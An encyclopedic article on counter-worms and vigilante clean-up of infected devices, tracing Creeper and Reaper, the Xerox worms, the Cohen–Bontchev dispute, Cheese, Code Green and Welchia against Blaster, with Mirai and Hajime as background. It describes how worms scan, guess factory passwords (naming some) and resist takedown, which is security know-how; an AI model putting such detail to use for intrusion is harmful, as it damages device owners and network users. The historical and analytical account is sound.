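# Counter-worms and vigilante clean-up of infected devices

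## Worms, botnets and infected machines whose owners do nothing

A counter-worm is a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer to remove another worm or close the security hole that worm uses. It is a form of vigilante remediation, which means cleaning, patching or disabling other people's devices without their consent or legal authority. The practice dates from the 1970s, when programmers tried it on a research network, and has since spread to office computers, home routers and security cameras. Police forces and technology companies now carry out similar operations with a court's permission. Some writers on AI have proposed using AI systems against other AI systems in much the same way.

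Most of these efforts respond to cases where a machine carries malicious software, its owner does not know or does not act, and other people suffer the damage.

### How a worm spreads

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without a user's help. It scans the network for machines that respond, tries to break into each one by exploiting a software flaw or guessing a password, and leaves a copy of itself wherever it succeeds. Each copy then does the same, so the number of infections at first grows exponentially. A worm that doubled every hour would go from one machine to more than 16 million in a day, if that many vulnerable machines existed. In practice, growth slows as vulnerable machines that are not yet infected become scarce.

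Mirai, which appeared on 1 August 2016, infected Internet of Things (IoT) devices, small connected machines such as cameras, video recorders and home routers. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, explains how it worked, based on the source code its author published on a hacking forum that September. An infected device sent connection requests to random internet addresses, looking for Telnet, an old service for controlling a machine remotely with typed commands. If a device answered, Mirai tried ten logins drawn at random from a built-in list of 62. Many were factory settings, such as the password "vizxv" for Dahua cameras and "xc3511" for a Chinese-made video recorder. When a login worked, the infected device sent the address and password to a report server. A separate loading program then logged in, identified the type of system and installed the matching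 version of Mirai.

That last step means Mirai was not purely a worm, since infected devices only found the victims and the operator's loader copied the malware onto them. It still spread quickly. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 834 scanning devices in the first minute, about 11,000 within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The number initially doubled every 75 minutes, much more slowly than Blaster, a 2003 Windows worm that doubled every nine minutes. Mirai then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. It rose briefly to 600,000 in late November 2016, after a new version exploited a flaw in certain routers, and had fallen to roughly 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

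### How an operator commands a botnet

A botnet is a set of infected machines that an operator can command together. The servers or messages that carry the orders are called command-and-control. Mirai used the simplest arrangement, in which each infected device connected to a central server and waited for an instruction giving a target, a method of attack and a duration. While it waited, the device kept scanning for new victims.

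A central server is convenient for a botnet's operator, but it is also a weak point. Anyone who seizes it, or the domain name that leads to it, cuts the operator off from the whole botnet at once. This operation, known as a takedown, leaves the malicious software on the devices, along with the security hole it came through. Mirai was also harder to take down because rivals set up their own botnets after its code became public. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure, so seizing one group would have left the other 32 running.

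In a peer-to-peer botnet the infected machines pass commands to one another, so there is no central server to seize. Hajime, a contemporary of Mirai that infected many of the same devices, works this way. *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, by Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, reports that it uses the public directory of the file-sharing system BitTorrent, which is spread across the users' own computers. Every day each infected machine computes a lookup key from a known file name and the date, then asks the directory who has that file. The directory returns a list of other infected machines, and the machine downloads the file from one of them. The file lists the current versions of the program and carries a digital signature, which the machine checks to confirm that the file came from the operator. An authority would have to interfere with a directory that ordinary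 BitTorrent users share to block the lookups, and would need the operator's signing key to issue false orders.

### A home camera and a distant website

In September 2016, a home security camera in Colombia, the country with the second-most Mirai infections after Brazil, could be infected if its owner had left the factory password unchanged. An infected video recorder on another continent would reach the camera's address and try up to ten logins. If one worked, a loader would install Mirai, and the camera would keep filming as usual.

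On 21 September the command server sends out a target: Krebs on Security, the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who had recently exposed a service selling attacks for hire. The camera and a great many other devices begin sending the site useless traffic in a distributed denial-of-service attack, which works by sending a website more data than it can handle. The attack peaked at 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average of the 269 attacks the site had suffered in four years. Antonakakis and colleagues compared a sample of 12,847 attacking addresses with those they had seen scanning in Mirai's distinctive way, and 96.4% matched.

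The attack on Krebs's site peaked at about three megabits per second per device, assuming 200,000 devices, the low end of the botnet's size that month. That is roughly the load of one video stream, which few households would notice. The effect on Krebs was much more noticeable. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* recounts that the company protecting his site from such attacks withdrew its support, and he had to move the site elsewhere.

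A month later another Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites' addresses, and many people lost access to Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. Bursztein concludes from the botnet's other targets that its operator was probably fighting over online games and did not intend to disrupt the famous sites.

### Why the machines stay infected

Schneier (2016), in *Security Economics of the Internet of Things*, explained the camera owner's inaction as an externality, an effect of a purchase on people who had no part in it. The device was cheap and still works, and its owner has never heard of the victim. The manufacturer now sells newer models, and its customers chose on price and features. Schneier compared the result to "invisible pollution" and concluded that only government could correct it.

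He went too far in one respect, writing that the only way to update a home router is to throw it away and buy another. Many routers accept new firmware, the software built into the device, and some fetch it by themselves. In November 2016 a Mirai variant knocked some 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers offline. The German provider had an automatic update mechanism and could repair them quickly with little effort from customers. (The variant's operator later said in court that he had never meant the routers to stop working. He had wanted to use them. A program that enters devices by the hundred thousand can break them by accident, whatever its author has in mind, and that applies to well-meaning authors too.)

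The economic argument still holds after this correction, because an update helps only if somebody installs it. People buy cameras and routers to set up once and forget, as Bursztein observes, and seldom patch them by hand. Some models have a password in the firmware that the owner cannot change. Others never receive updates, or stop receiving them when the manufacturer ends support, though the device may run for another decade.

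Outsiders struggle to warn the owner of an infected device because they cannot look up the owner from its internet address, and often cannot tell what kind of device it is. The internet provider knows which customer is using the address. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, worked with a European provider to test whether notifying customers helped remove infections. They randomly assigned customers with Mirai infections to three groups: 40 received an email; 40 were quarantined, losing normal internet access until they responded to a warning page; and 43 were not notified for two weeks. After 14 days, 92% of the quarantined group were clean, compared with 77% of the emailed group and 74% of those not notified. The difference between the last two groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

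The groups were small, but the pattern fits the externality account well. Unlike an email, quarantine gives owners a reason of their own to deal with an infection that harms other people. It also creates a problem for the provider, because about half of the quarantined customers called the help desk and a few threatened to cancel their contracts. Çetin and colleagues expect that weak incentives will make the method hard to extend to other providers.

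The 74% also needs explaining, since nobody had told those customers anything. Mirai ran only in a device's working memory, so switching the device off erased it, and people switch devices off for many reasons. Many individual infections were therefore short, some under an hour. Yet the total number of Mirai infections stayed roughly constant during the trial, because new ones replaced those that vanished.

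### Disinfection and patching

Disinfection removes malicious software from a machine. Patching changes the machine's software so that a known flaw no longer lets anyone in. If the flaw is a factory password, changing the password or blocking the port (a numbered entrance for one kind of network traffic) has the same effect. A disinfected machine that still has the flaw can catch the same worm again, and a worm that got in before the machine was patched may still be running.

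In a laboratory, Çetin and colleagues infected seven devices with Mirai and then restarted them, which stopped the infection in every one. They then reconnected the devices to the internet with their factory settings unchanged. The router was reinfected after an average of 1 minute 50 seconds, the satellite TV receiver after less than six minutes, and the slowest of three storage units after 47 minutes. Only the camera stayed clean for the full 48 hours of the test, because its Telnet service refused all logins for half an hour after each wrong guess, and Mirai's constant guessing kept it locked.

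Results were better in real homes, where only five of 97 quarantined customers in an earlier phase of the study showed another infection in the following five months. Some had unplugged the device for good or reset a router in a way that closed its open ports. But most of the customers who had received no warning also stayed clean for at least three weeks after the trial, and Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation. So a restart clearly does not cure a device connected directly to the internet with its factory password, but it remains uncertain how many household devices are in that position.

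Criminals also close security holes. Once installed, Mirai shut down the device's remote-login services and ended any rival malware it found, to keep the machine for its operator. Hajime blocks four ports on the devices it enters, presumably for the same reason. The difference between a criminal and a vigilante here is how they use the machine afterwards, which an owner or a police officer cannot tell from the blocked port.

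Ten years later, new botnets of such machines are still appearing. In August 2026, *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) described one built on Mirai's framework. It turns infected devices into proxies, through which strangers route their traffic so that it appears to come from the owner's home. On 2 November, Google announced that it and several partners had dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes used for the same purpose. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reported that the boxes had left the factory infected and that Google held the Chinese manufacturer responsible. Advice to install the manufacturer's updates is therefore of little use to the owners of these boxes.

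### Four choices for anyone who steps in

If the owner of an infected device does not act, and manufacturers and providers have little reason to, someone else may decide to. When that is permissible and whether it works depend a good deal on four choices.

Clean-up methods differ in whether the remedy spreads by itself or someone operates it from outside. A self-spreading program reaches devices that nobody has listed, but its author may be unable to stop it. An outside operator contacts each device from machines they control and can stop at any time.

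Remedies also differ in what they do to the device. A remedy can repair the device by removing the malicious software, closing the security hole, or both. It can guard the device by staying on it and keeping other intruders out. It can also destroy the device so that no one can use it for attacks. Bricking a device means damaging its software so badly that it stops working until someone reinstalls the software or replaces the device.

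The owner's consent or a court order may permit an intervention. Without either, the person behind it risks prosecution, however good the motive. Interventions also differ in whether they can be reversed. A restart may unblock a port, but few owners could reinstall the firmware of a bricked camera.

| Case | Spread | Effect on the device | Authorised? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welchia, a counter-worm against Blaster | Self-spreading | Repairs: removes Blaster, installs Microsoft's patch | No | Largely, though not the forced restart or the network traffic |
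| Hajime | Self-spreading | Guards: blocks four ports and stays | No | Yes, often by a restart |
| BrickerBot | Operated from outside | Destroys: bricks the device | No | Only by reinstalling or replacing |
| A typical police clean-up | Operated from outside, often through seized command servers | Repairs: removes the malicious software, often leaves the hole | Yes, usually by a court | Largely; the device keeps working |

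The table doesn't show what an intervener could do next. Herwig and colleagues had seen no attack from Hajime when they published their study in 2019, but its operator could still send new code to every machine in the botnet, which had at times exceeded 90,000 machines. Permission also doesn't determine whether a clean-up works. Welchia installed the correct patch without anyone's consent, while a lawful police operation can leave the device open to the next worm that scans it.

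## The first hunter programs and the dispute over good viruses, 1971–2001

### Creeper and Reaper

Reaper was probably the first program to hunt another across a network. Its target, Creeper, was harmless, and everyone whose machines Reaper visited cooperated. Bob Thomas, a programmer at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), wrote Creeper. In the early 1970s he was developing RSEXEC, software that let a running program move between computers on the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. A program might move to a less busy computer, or to the one that held the data it needed.

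Thomas wrote Creeper to demonstrate this. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) reports that it started printing a file, stopped, found another computer running the TENEX operating system, transferred itself there with its files, and resumed running. It ran on one machine at a time, and on each it printed "I'm the creeper. Catch me if you can."

Ray Tomlinson, a colleague better known for inventing email, then wrote a version of Creeper that sometimes copied itself as well as moving. He also wrote Reaper, which travelled the same way, looked for copies of Creeper and logged them out. In OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014), he explained that a copying program with a bug might fail to notice that it had already visited a site and go on copying itself forever. That possibility led to Reaper, but when the interviewer asked directly about his motive, he said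 he had done it purely for the satisfaction.

Tomlinson recalled that one difficulty was determining when Reaper had finished. Only about 28 ARPANET sites ran TENEX, so Reaper could keep a complete list of them, which nobody has for the internet, and visit them all unless the network became disconnected. A copy of Creeper might still have moved back to a machine that Reaper had already checked, but with so few machines Reaper could go round again.

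Creeper never caused an outbreak, though popular accounts often call it the first computer virus and Reaper the antivirus program that ended the outbreak. BBN ran Creeper only a few times, mostly on its own computers, and the operators of the other machines were collaborators who had agreed to install RSEXEC. SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that monitors attacks, also found that the operators had agreed to the test and that it did no harm. Thomas's original version did not copy itself. Creeper is usually dated to 1971, which is plausible, but Shoch and Hupp, who pieced the history together from participants' memories, placed this work only in the early 1970s. Reaper has no firm date.

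Both programs also entered each machine through RSEXEC, whose purpose was to let them in, so Reaper is a weak precedent for breaking into strangers' computers to clean them. Tomlinson was asked whether a modern Reaper could clear malicious software from today's networks. He considered it for "about 45 seconds" and said he did not think it practical.

### The Xerox worm

John Shoch and Jon Hupp wrote their own worms at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). The laboratory had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network, many of them idle at night, and the worms put the idle machines to use. *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1980) described the worms, though accounts often date them to 1982, the year of the journal article.

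Each worm was a single computation spread over several machines, with a "segment" running on each. To add a machine, a segment queried one address after another until a computer signaled that it was idle. It then sent that computer a request to restart over the network and supplied a copy of itself as the program to load. The segments sent one another regular status reports, and if one stopped reporting, the others found a replacement.

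Shoch and Hupp left out any code for using a disk, so that a worm could not overwrite one left in a drive. A worm also could not force an Alto to restart, because the machine had to accept the request. But after leaving a small worm running one night, they came back to find dozens of machines crashed. When they restarted one, the worm soon loaded itself again and the machine crashed. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that every new segment failed as it started and the surviving segments kept looking for more machines. They could not tell where those segments were running, and some of the machines were in locked rooms.

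They had an emergency stop, a special packet (a small unit of network data) that halted every segment. It worked at once, but left "100 dead machines scattered around the building". A crashed Alto could not use the network, so someone had to walk to each one to restart it.

Shoch and Hupp never fully explained that night, but they found other ways for a worm to grow by mistake. If a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable and someone disconnects the middle, each segment stops receiving reports, treats the other as dead and starts a replacement on another machine. When the cable is reconnected, there are two worms instead of one. Shoch and Hupp made the programs exchange more information, and had a segment shut itself down if it kept failing to receive reports. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that could shrink or stop any worm that grew past a limit. After that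 the worms ran without problems, one for over a month.

Shoch and Hupp lost control of a program that was only meant to keep itself running, even though the machines were alike, their users had agreed, and the two men could walk to each computer. They recovered because they had built a stop command beforehand and the network carried it to every copy. A counter-worm on the internet would need a stop command that worked equally well on strangers' machines, including any that were switched off when the command was sent.

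### Cohen's case for benevolent viruses

Fred Cohen, an American computer scientist, formally defined the computer virus in 1984 as, roughly, a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) showed that complete defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems, but he also thought that self-copying programs could be useful.

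He argued that most computers do almost nothing most of the time, and that a program able to move and multiply could find that spare capacity and apply it to very large problems. IT World Canada's *Viruses* describes his vision as one in which programs would outlast the hardware they ran on.

He also proposed a virus that would compress each program file it infected, to save disk space. His later "maintenance virus" was closer to a worm and did chores such as deleting temporary files on the machines it reached. It ran only on machines where the user or administrator had created a file with a certain name, which served as an invitation. Each copy recorded how much work it had done, and the virus terminated copies that did too little, to keep the number of copies in line with the amount of work. An administrator could remove the virus by deleting the invitation file.

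Cohen argued for good viruses at length in two books published in 1994. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Worms and Leeches* (2008), antivirus researchers generally reacted to the idea with distaste. In *Interview with Fred Cohen*, Cohen complained that many in computer security had blackballed him for refusing to renounce it, and that some academics found it easier to win grants by attacking new ideas than by considering them fairly.

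### Bontchev's twelve objections

Vesselin Bontchev, of the Virus Test Center at the University of Hamburg, gave the most thorough reply in 1994. He had asked members of Virus-L, an online forum, why they thought a beneficial virus was a bad idea. In *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, he sorted their answers into twelve objections and then tried to design a program that would meet them all.

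| Type | Objection | Can a careful design meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Control: the author cannot choose where it spreads | Yes: it goes only where the owner has sent a signed invitation |
| Technical | Recognition: antivirus software cannot tell good from bad | Yes: it carries a digital signature and modifies no other program |
| Technical | Resources: copies use up memory, disk space and processor time | Yes: one small copy per machine |
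| Technical | Bugs: the author cannot recall faulty copies | Yes: signed messages order copies to update or stop |
| Technical | Compatibility: it breaks some programs | Mostly: the risk falls to that of any new software |
| Technical | Effectiveness: an ordinary program could do the job | Only for a few tasks |
| Ethical and legal | It changes people's data without permission | Yes: by invitation |
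| Ethical and legal | It can void copyright, ownership or support rights | Yes: it leaves other programs alone |
| Ethical and legal | Misuse: an attacker could add harmful code | Largely: the signature exposes any change |
| Ethical and legal | Responsibility: it gives virus writers an excuse | No: this needs law and public condemnation |
| Psychological | Users no longer trust their machines | Partly: full records and an easy way to remove it |
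| Psychological | The word "virus" frightens people | No, except by calling it something else |

Some of these objections came from real cases. A lawyer with poor eyesight relied on software that enlarged text. When his computer caught a fairly harmless virus, the software's maker refused all support until he had removed the virus and reinstalled from clean originals. Bontchev also showed why a virus that asks permission before it infects, the obvious answer to the control problem, can be dangerous. If a hospital computer has to run a program urgently and the virus interrupts to ask permission when no operator is nearby to reply, the delay could kill a patient.

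In Bontchev's own design, a company publishes a program with a digital signature, but no copy is sent until an administrator posts a signed invitation. The nearest distribution site then sends a copy, which proves its identity before it installs. Cohen's maintenance virus also needed an invitation, but the virus checked only the name of a file, and an attacker could easily have altered the virus itself. Bontchev also thought it pointless, since each machine could delete its own temporary files on a schedule.

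Bontchev was much more critical of "anti-virus" viruses, the direct ancestors of the counter-worm. Some existing viruses already removed others. Den Zuko, for instance, deleted a virus called Brain and took its place. Several people had written viruses meant only to remove other viruses, but users rejected them as just another infection. Bontchev found that the idea failed ten of his twelve conditions.

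(His history is less reliable. He wrote that runaway worms forced Shoch and Hupp to stop their experiments, whereas they reported bringing the worms under control and running them for weeks.)

Part of the dispute was about what counts as a virus, as Bontchev recognised. Cohen's definition is so broad that it covers DISKCOPY, a standard program for duplicating disks, when the disk being copied contains DISKCOPY itself. Bontchev's best example of a good virus was a company system that checked each PC as it logged in and offered to install the latest antivirus software. PCs whose users refused could not join the network. Few people would call that system a virus, and Bontchev advised against using the word.

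His solution of requiring an invitation answers the objections about control and permission, but it limits vigilante remediation because owners who don't know their camera is infected will not send one. Schneier later argued in *Benevolent Worms* that this conflict between permission and spread is general, because good software distribution gives users choice and lets them uninstall, and both make a worm spread less well. The company system avoids the problem because the company owns the network and can set terms for joining it. An internet provider that quarantines infected customers has similar power, and so does not need a worm.

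### Cheese, May 2001

By 2001 people were writing counter-worms for the internet and releasing them without permission. *Cheese Worm* (Lee, 2001), a mailing-list post of 16 May, reported a worm that had appeared about two days earlier. The worm's code included a comment that "it was written to try and do some good".

The Cheese worm cleaned up after Lion, another worm, which broke into Linux servers through a flaw in BIND, a program that looks up internet addresses. Computerworld's *New worm tries to fix infected Linux systems* reported that Lion stole passwords, installed hacking tools and left the machine open to attack at port 10008. Anyone could use that port to reach a root shell, a command line with full control of the machine. Cheese scanned for these shells and entered through them.

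Once inside, it deleted every line that mentioned the standard shell program from the file listing which network services the machine should start. It then restarted those services and, as The Register reported, killed all running shell processes. This closed Lion's back door but could also stop legitimate work, since many ordinary tasks on a Linux server run through the same shell. It did not repair the hole in BIND that had let Lion in, and it could not undo the theft of passwords.

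Cheese then scanned blocks of about 65,000 addresses for more open shells, and kept going until someone killed it. It could enter only machines that already had the back door, and closing the door kept other copies out. But to find those machines, it had to probe others that didn't have the back door. On the same mailing list, Joerg Weber complained that a night of connection attempts had swamped his firewall's logs.

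Cheese certainly reached the public internet. The *CERT Summary* from CERT/CC, the internet security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, described a pattern of probes to port 10008 that the worm might be contributing to. It is unknown how many machines the worm entered.

### Code Green and CRClean, September 2001

Code Red, a much larger target, infected web servers running Microsoft's software. CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, counted some 359,000 infected machines within fourteen hours on 19 July 2001. On 1 September a programmer using the name Herbert HexXer posted the source code of a counter-worm, Code Green, to the security mailing list BugTraq. He warned that he would "not take responsibility for any damage" it caused, according to LinuxSecurity's *Automatic patching*. Markus Kern replied with a rival program, CRClean, which he had deliberately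 broken before posting.

The two differed in how they found machines to clean. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, by Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, includes this among the five features it uses to classify worms. Code Green scanned for victims, as Code Red did. The internet then had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so a program guessing at random would have hit one of those 359,000 servers roughly once in 12,000 tries. The other probes would have gone to empty addresses or unaffected machines, and every new copy would have sent more of them.

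CRClean waited on a machine until an infected server attacked that machine, then used the same security hole to enter the server, remove the worm and install itself. The attack revealed the server's address and showed that it was infected, so CRClean did not scan for targets and sent nothing to uninfected machines. It would have stopped spreading once the attacks stopped.

With this design, CRClean could not protect a vulnerable server before Code Red reached it, and it would have spread slowly at first, while few copies were waiting for attacks. It also did not solve the problem of permission, since the owner of an infected server had not chosen to attack anyone and had not agreed to run either program.

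There is no good evidence that either program ever spread. HexXer had published Code Green as working parts for others to assemble, and CRClean needed repair before anyone could release it. Code Green still caused some confusion. On 18 September, administrators on another mailing list saw a sudden wave of attacks and wondered whether it was the cause. In *Code Green???* (Adams, 2001), one of them had compared the traffic with a published description and thought it looked different, but they were still investigating. The timing fits Nimda, a hostile worm that appeared that morning. Either way, the administrators had to spend time on the question, which was Bontchev's point about recognition. The first large test of the wider dispute came two years later, when someone released Welchia against Blaster.

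## Welchia against Blaster, 2003–2004

### A patch, a worm and a counter-worm

On 16 July 2003 Microsoft published a patch for a flaw in the Windows remote procedure call (RPC) service, which lets a program on one computer run functions on another. Windows 2000 and Windows XP ran the service by default, and anyone who could send it a malformed request could take over the machine. A security researcher posted a working attack to a mailing list on 26 July. On 11 August someone released Blaster, a worm built on that code.

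Blaster's attack crashed the RPC service, which caused Windows to restart. Morrison's *Blaster Revisited* tells a story, based on real cases, of an electricity company that lost more than $1 million in revenue because its payment terminals in shops kept restarting. Nineteen research universities spent an average of $299,579 each on five weeks of recovery from Blaster and its variants. The worm was also programmed to make infected machines flood windowsupdate.com, a Microsoft address connected with the company's patch service, from 16 August.

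Estimates of how many machines Blaster infected vary widely. Researchers monitoring a block of about 16 million unused addresses, where nearly all traffic comes from mistakes or attacks, detected Blaster from about 106,000 addresses on its busiest day. A project that pools firewall logs recorded 208,000, and Microsoft later reported that its removal tool had cleaned eight million computers in one month.

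The Blaster outbreak faded quickly. The number of machines attacking the unused block began to fall within eight hours, then halved about every 12 hours for some four days as owners patched or unplugged machines and networks blocked the traffic. After that it levelled off. Welchia cannot have caused that fall, because it appeared on 18 August, a week after Blaster.

### What Welchia did on a machine

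Peter Ferrie, Frédéric Perriot and Péter Ször, researchers at the security company Symantec, analyzed Welchia (also called Nachi) in Virus Bulletin in October 2003. The worm went through ranges of internet addresses and pinged each one, sending a small packet to check whether a machine was there. If a machine replied, Welchia attacked it through the RPC flaw or through a second flaw, in Microsoft's web server software, which had been public since March. A successful attack made the victim connect back to the attacking machine and download the worm. The new copy installed itself as a Windows service, a program that starts with the machine, under a name that looked like part of Windows.

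Welchia then ended any running program called "msblast" and deleted the file msblast.exe. Because it recognised Blaster only by name, it missed versions that used other file names. Griffith (2004), in *Nachi to the Rescue?*, pointed out that two other variants were already circulating when Welchia came out.

Next, the worm checked for the July patch. If the patch was missing, Welchia downloaded it from Microsoft's website, installed it and restarted the machine to apply it. The worm contained eight fixed download addresses, which covered only the English, Korean, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese editions of Windows 2000 and XP. (Virus Bulletin's analysis also lists Japanese, but none of the eight addresses leads to a Japanese patch.) On a German or French computer, Welchia could therefore remove Blaster without fixing the vulnerability that Blaster had exploited.

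After patching a machine, Welchia stayed on it and searched for more machines. It never patched the web server flaw. Virus Bulletin's analysts noted that each RPC patch left both worms with one fewer machine to infect, but Welchia could still infect plenty of unpatched web servers. They suggested calling it a "jealous worm" rather than a "good worm". Corll (2004), an incident responder at an insurance company, likewise compared Welchia in *Case Study* to intruders who take over a computer and then patch it to keep rivals out.

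The author may still have meant well. F-Secure found text in the code that the worm never displayed, which included the words "I love my wife & baby" and "2004 will remove myself" and ended with an apology to somebody called zhongli. An administrator could also stop Welchia easily with the ordinary Windows command for stopping a service. Its RPC attack left the RPC service running, and the computers it infected did not keep restarting as those infected by Blaster did.

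The web server attack was much cruder and worked only on editions of Windows for languages such as Chinese, whose characters need two bytes each. On a typical US English server, it took down the website without infecting the machine, so the worm installed no patch.

### Why the pings flooded networks

Most of the damage came from Welchia's search for new machines to infect. In each round, it pinged all 65,536 addresses in the block around its own machine, then three nearby blocks of the same size. It then pinged one block from a built-in list of 76, most of which belonged to Chinese organisations, and finally 65,536 random addresses. Each infected machine therefore sent 393,216 pings before starting the next round.

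Each ping was only 92 bytes, but a branch office with a 56-kilobit line would have needed about 14 minutes to carry the pings for one block, with no room for other traffic. On faster internal networks, the number of packets mattered more than their size. Corll explains that a router must decide where to send each packet and stores those it cannot handle immediately. If too many arrive, the router can fail and cut off everyone behind it.

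Many addresses in a company's block have no machine behind them, and the router may also have to reply that they are unreachable. A thousand infected machines would send more than 65 million pings into their own organisation's block at the start of each round. A firewall at the edge of the network could not stop these pings because they came from inside. A laptop infected at home could bring the worm into the office.

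Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* instead attributed the collapse of corporate networks to too many PCs downloading the patch at once. The downloads may well have added to the load, but a machine needed the patch only once, while it sent pings for as long as the worm ran. The pings also reached the wider internet, where SANS Internet Storm Center's *Increase in ICMP scans* reported a remarkable rise over a few hours, with the same byte repeated throughout the contents of each packet.

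That pattern made infected machines easy to find. UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm* described staff tracking them down by their heavy ping traffic. The worm's reliance on pings also made it fairly easy to contain. Corll's company set its routers to drop every ping, and because Welchia attacked only machines that had answered one, it could no longer cross from one part of the network to another. Blocking pings also deprived administrators of a basic tool for diagnosing network faults during the outbreak.

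### The damage

Welchia's best-documented victim was the Navy-Marine Corps Intranet, the US Navy's main office network. Its antivirus software had recognised Blaster and kept it out. According to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl*, the Navy was still testing Microsoft's patch, because earlier patches had caused problems, and was preparing to install it that week. Welchia got in before the antivirus company had issued an update that could detect it. It slowed web access almost to a standstill on 50,000 PCs, and clogged email and some shared drives. The Navy and its contractors had contained it by Wednesday 20 August.

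Accounts differ on how much of the network failed. In *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, Weaver (2003) passed on a press report that three-quarters of it was unusable, and called this the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. Route Fifty's figures, which include a total of 96,815 users at the time, suggest about half. A Navy captain also said that the network never shut down, and the Marine Corps escaped because it had not yet moved its systems across. The lower figure has better support because it comes with a count and interviews with officials. Part of the gap may come from different views of how slow a network must be to count as unusable.

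In September the State Department found Welchia on its network and shut the network down for nine hours to deal with it. Private companies had similar trouble. Scoop, a New Zealand news site, carried a statement from Symantec's local manager that Welchia was making critical servers unavailable and preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster.

The clean-up at Corll's insurer took more than four weeks instead of the planned two because staff often could not tell whose machine was infected. There were thousands of infected machines, and each took less than half an hour to clean. Staff sent warnings to the screens of infected computers asking the user to call, and cut the machine off from the network if nobody did.

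Blaster was on the insurer's network too, so some of this work would have been necessary anyway. Corll mostly blames administrators who had ignored the patch for a month. The Navy's case is better evidence of the harm Welchia did by itself, because Blaster had not got into the Navy's network.

### How many machines it repaired

Nobody seems to have counted the machines that Welchia patched. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* warned that Welchia "improperly installs" the patch, which might leave a machine open to attack and make the official patch difficult to install. The worm's version also did not appear in the Windows list of installed programs, where an owner would normally look. Microsoft told administrators to delete the record left by the worm's patch and then install a newer patch. It did not say how often the worm's installation failed.

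Failed patches are hard to notice even on a managed network. In Morrison's story, the electricity company's logs recorded that the patch had run on a group of laptops, but a security setting had blocked the patching program from replacing the files. The staff discovered this only when they checked the files after the laptops caught Blaster. When Welchia's patch failed on a home computer, there was usually nobody to check the files.

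Even when Welchia installed the July patch correctly, the patch was soon out of date. On 10 September, 23 days after Welchia appeared, Microsoft replaced that patch with one that fixed another serious flaw in the same service. Welchia kept downloading the old patch from its hard-coded addresses.

Network measurements show no clear effect of Welchia on Blaster. Researchers monitoring the unused block of addresses saw the number of attacking machines rise when Welchia arrived, presumably because Welchia used the same hole. The number then levelled off for several months, while Welchia was most active. It also changed very little when Welchia expired in January 2004, although Blaster should have rebounded if Welchia had been suppressing it. Microsoft released its own removal tool the same week, which could have hidden a rebound, but the researchers thought the tool had also made little difference.

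Blaster was still spreading a year after its release. In August and September 2004 the same researchers recorded it at more than 200,000 addresses. Because many computers change address from day to day, the researchers also counted infected networks of up to 256 addresses each, and found about 90,000.

Welchia could patch English Windows but not German, French or Italian Windows. If its patches had made a large and lasting difference, the United States' share of Blaster infections should have fallen between 2003 and 2004, but it was about 55% in both years. This is weak evidence, because owners in different countries also patched at different rates, but it does not support the idea that Welchia protected a large proportion of the machines it could patch.

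Most of the machines infected with Blaster in 2004 were probably not ones that Welchia had reached and failed to fix. About 73% of the small networks with Blaster in 2004 had shown no infection during the original outbreak. Blaster had moved to new hosts as people cleaned or retired the old ones. Welchia could not have helped computers that people bought, or reinstalled from old discs, after Welchia expired.

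Welchia also proved hard to remove. Brent Van Dussen, who had tracked the worm since August 2003, estimated that people had cleaned only 20–30% of the infected machines before it expired. He posted the estimate to a mailing list for network operators on 20 January 2004 (Van Dussen, 2004, *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*). He did not explain how he reached this figure, and one operator sees only part of the internet. Still, it fits what happened with Blaster, where most owners who had not patched a machine did not clean it either.

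### The end date

Welchia's one real safety device was a check of the computer's clock each time it started. If the year was 2004, the worm deleted its files and services and stopped. According to many accounts, it also stopped after 120 days, but Virus Bulletin's analysis describes only the check for 2004. Symantec's description of a later variant, *W32.Welchia.C.Worm*, does include the 120-day limit, so those accounts probably mix up the two variants.

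The mechanism mostly worked. Perriot ran a honeypot, a decoy machine that records attacks, from August 2003 to February 2004. *Strategies of Computer Worms* (2005), a book chapter by Ször, shows that the attacks it recorded dropped suddenly in early 2004. By then, about 30,000 different machines had attacked the honeypot's broadband network. Van Dussen also found that traffic had returned to normal after 1 January, and he thought this was because people had restarted their computers.

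Unlike the emergency packet that stopped the Xerox worm, an end date does not depend on the network. It works on a machine behind a firewall, and on one that was switched off when a stop command would have gone out. But nobody can bring the date forward. When the Navy's network slowed down in August, Welchia still had more than four months to run, and its author had no evident way to stop it early.

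The check itself had several weaknesses:

- The worm looked at the clock only when it started, so a server that nobody restarted could go on attacking others well into 2004.
- According to Griffith, the year had to be exactly 2004. A computer that stayed switched off for that whole year, or whose clock was wrong, would have kept the worm.
- Removal was incomplete. Corll set a test machine's clock to January 2004 and restarted it. The worm stopped sending pings, but its entries in the Windows settings database remained. Griffith found that a file-transfer program stayed behind as well.

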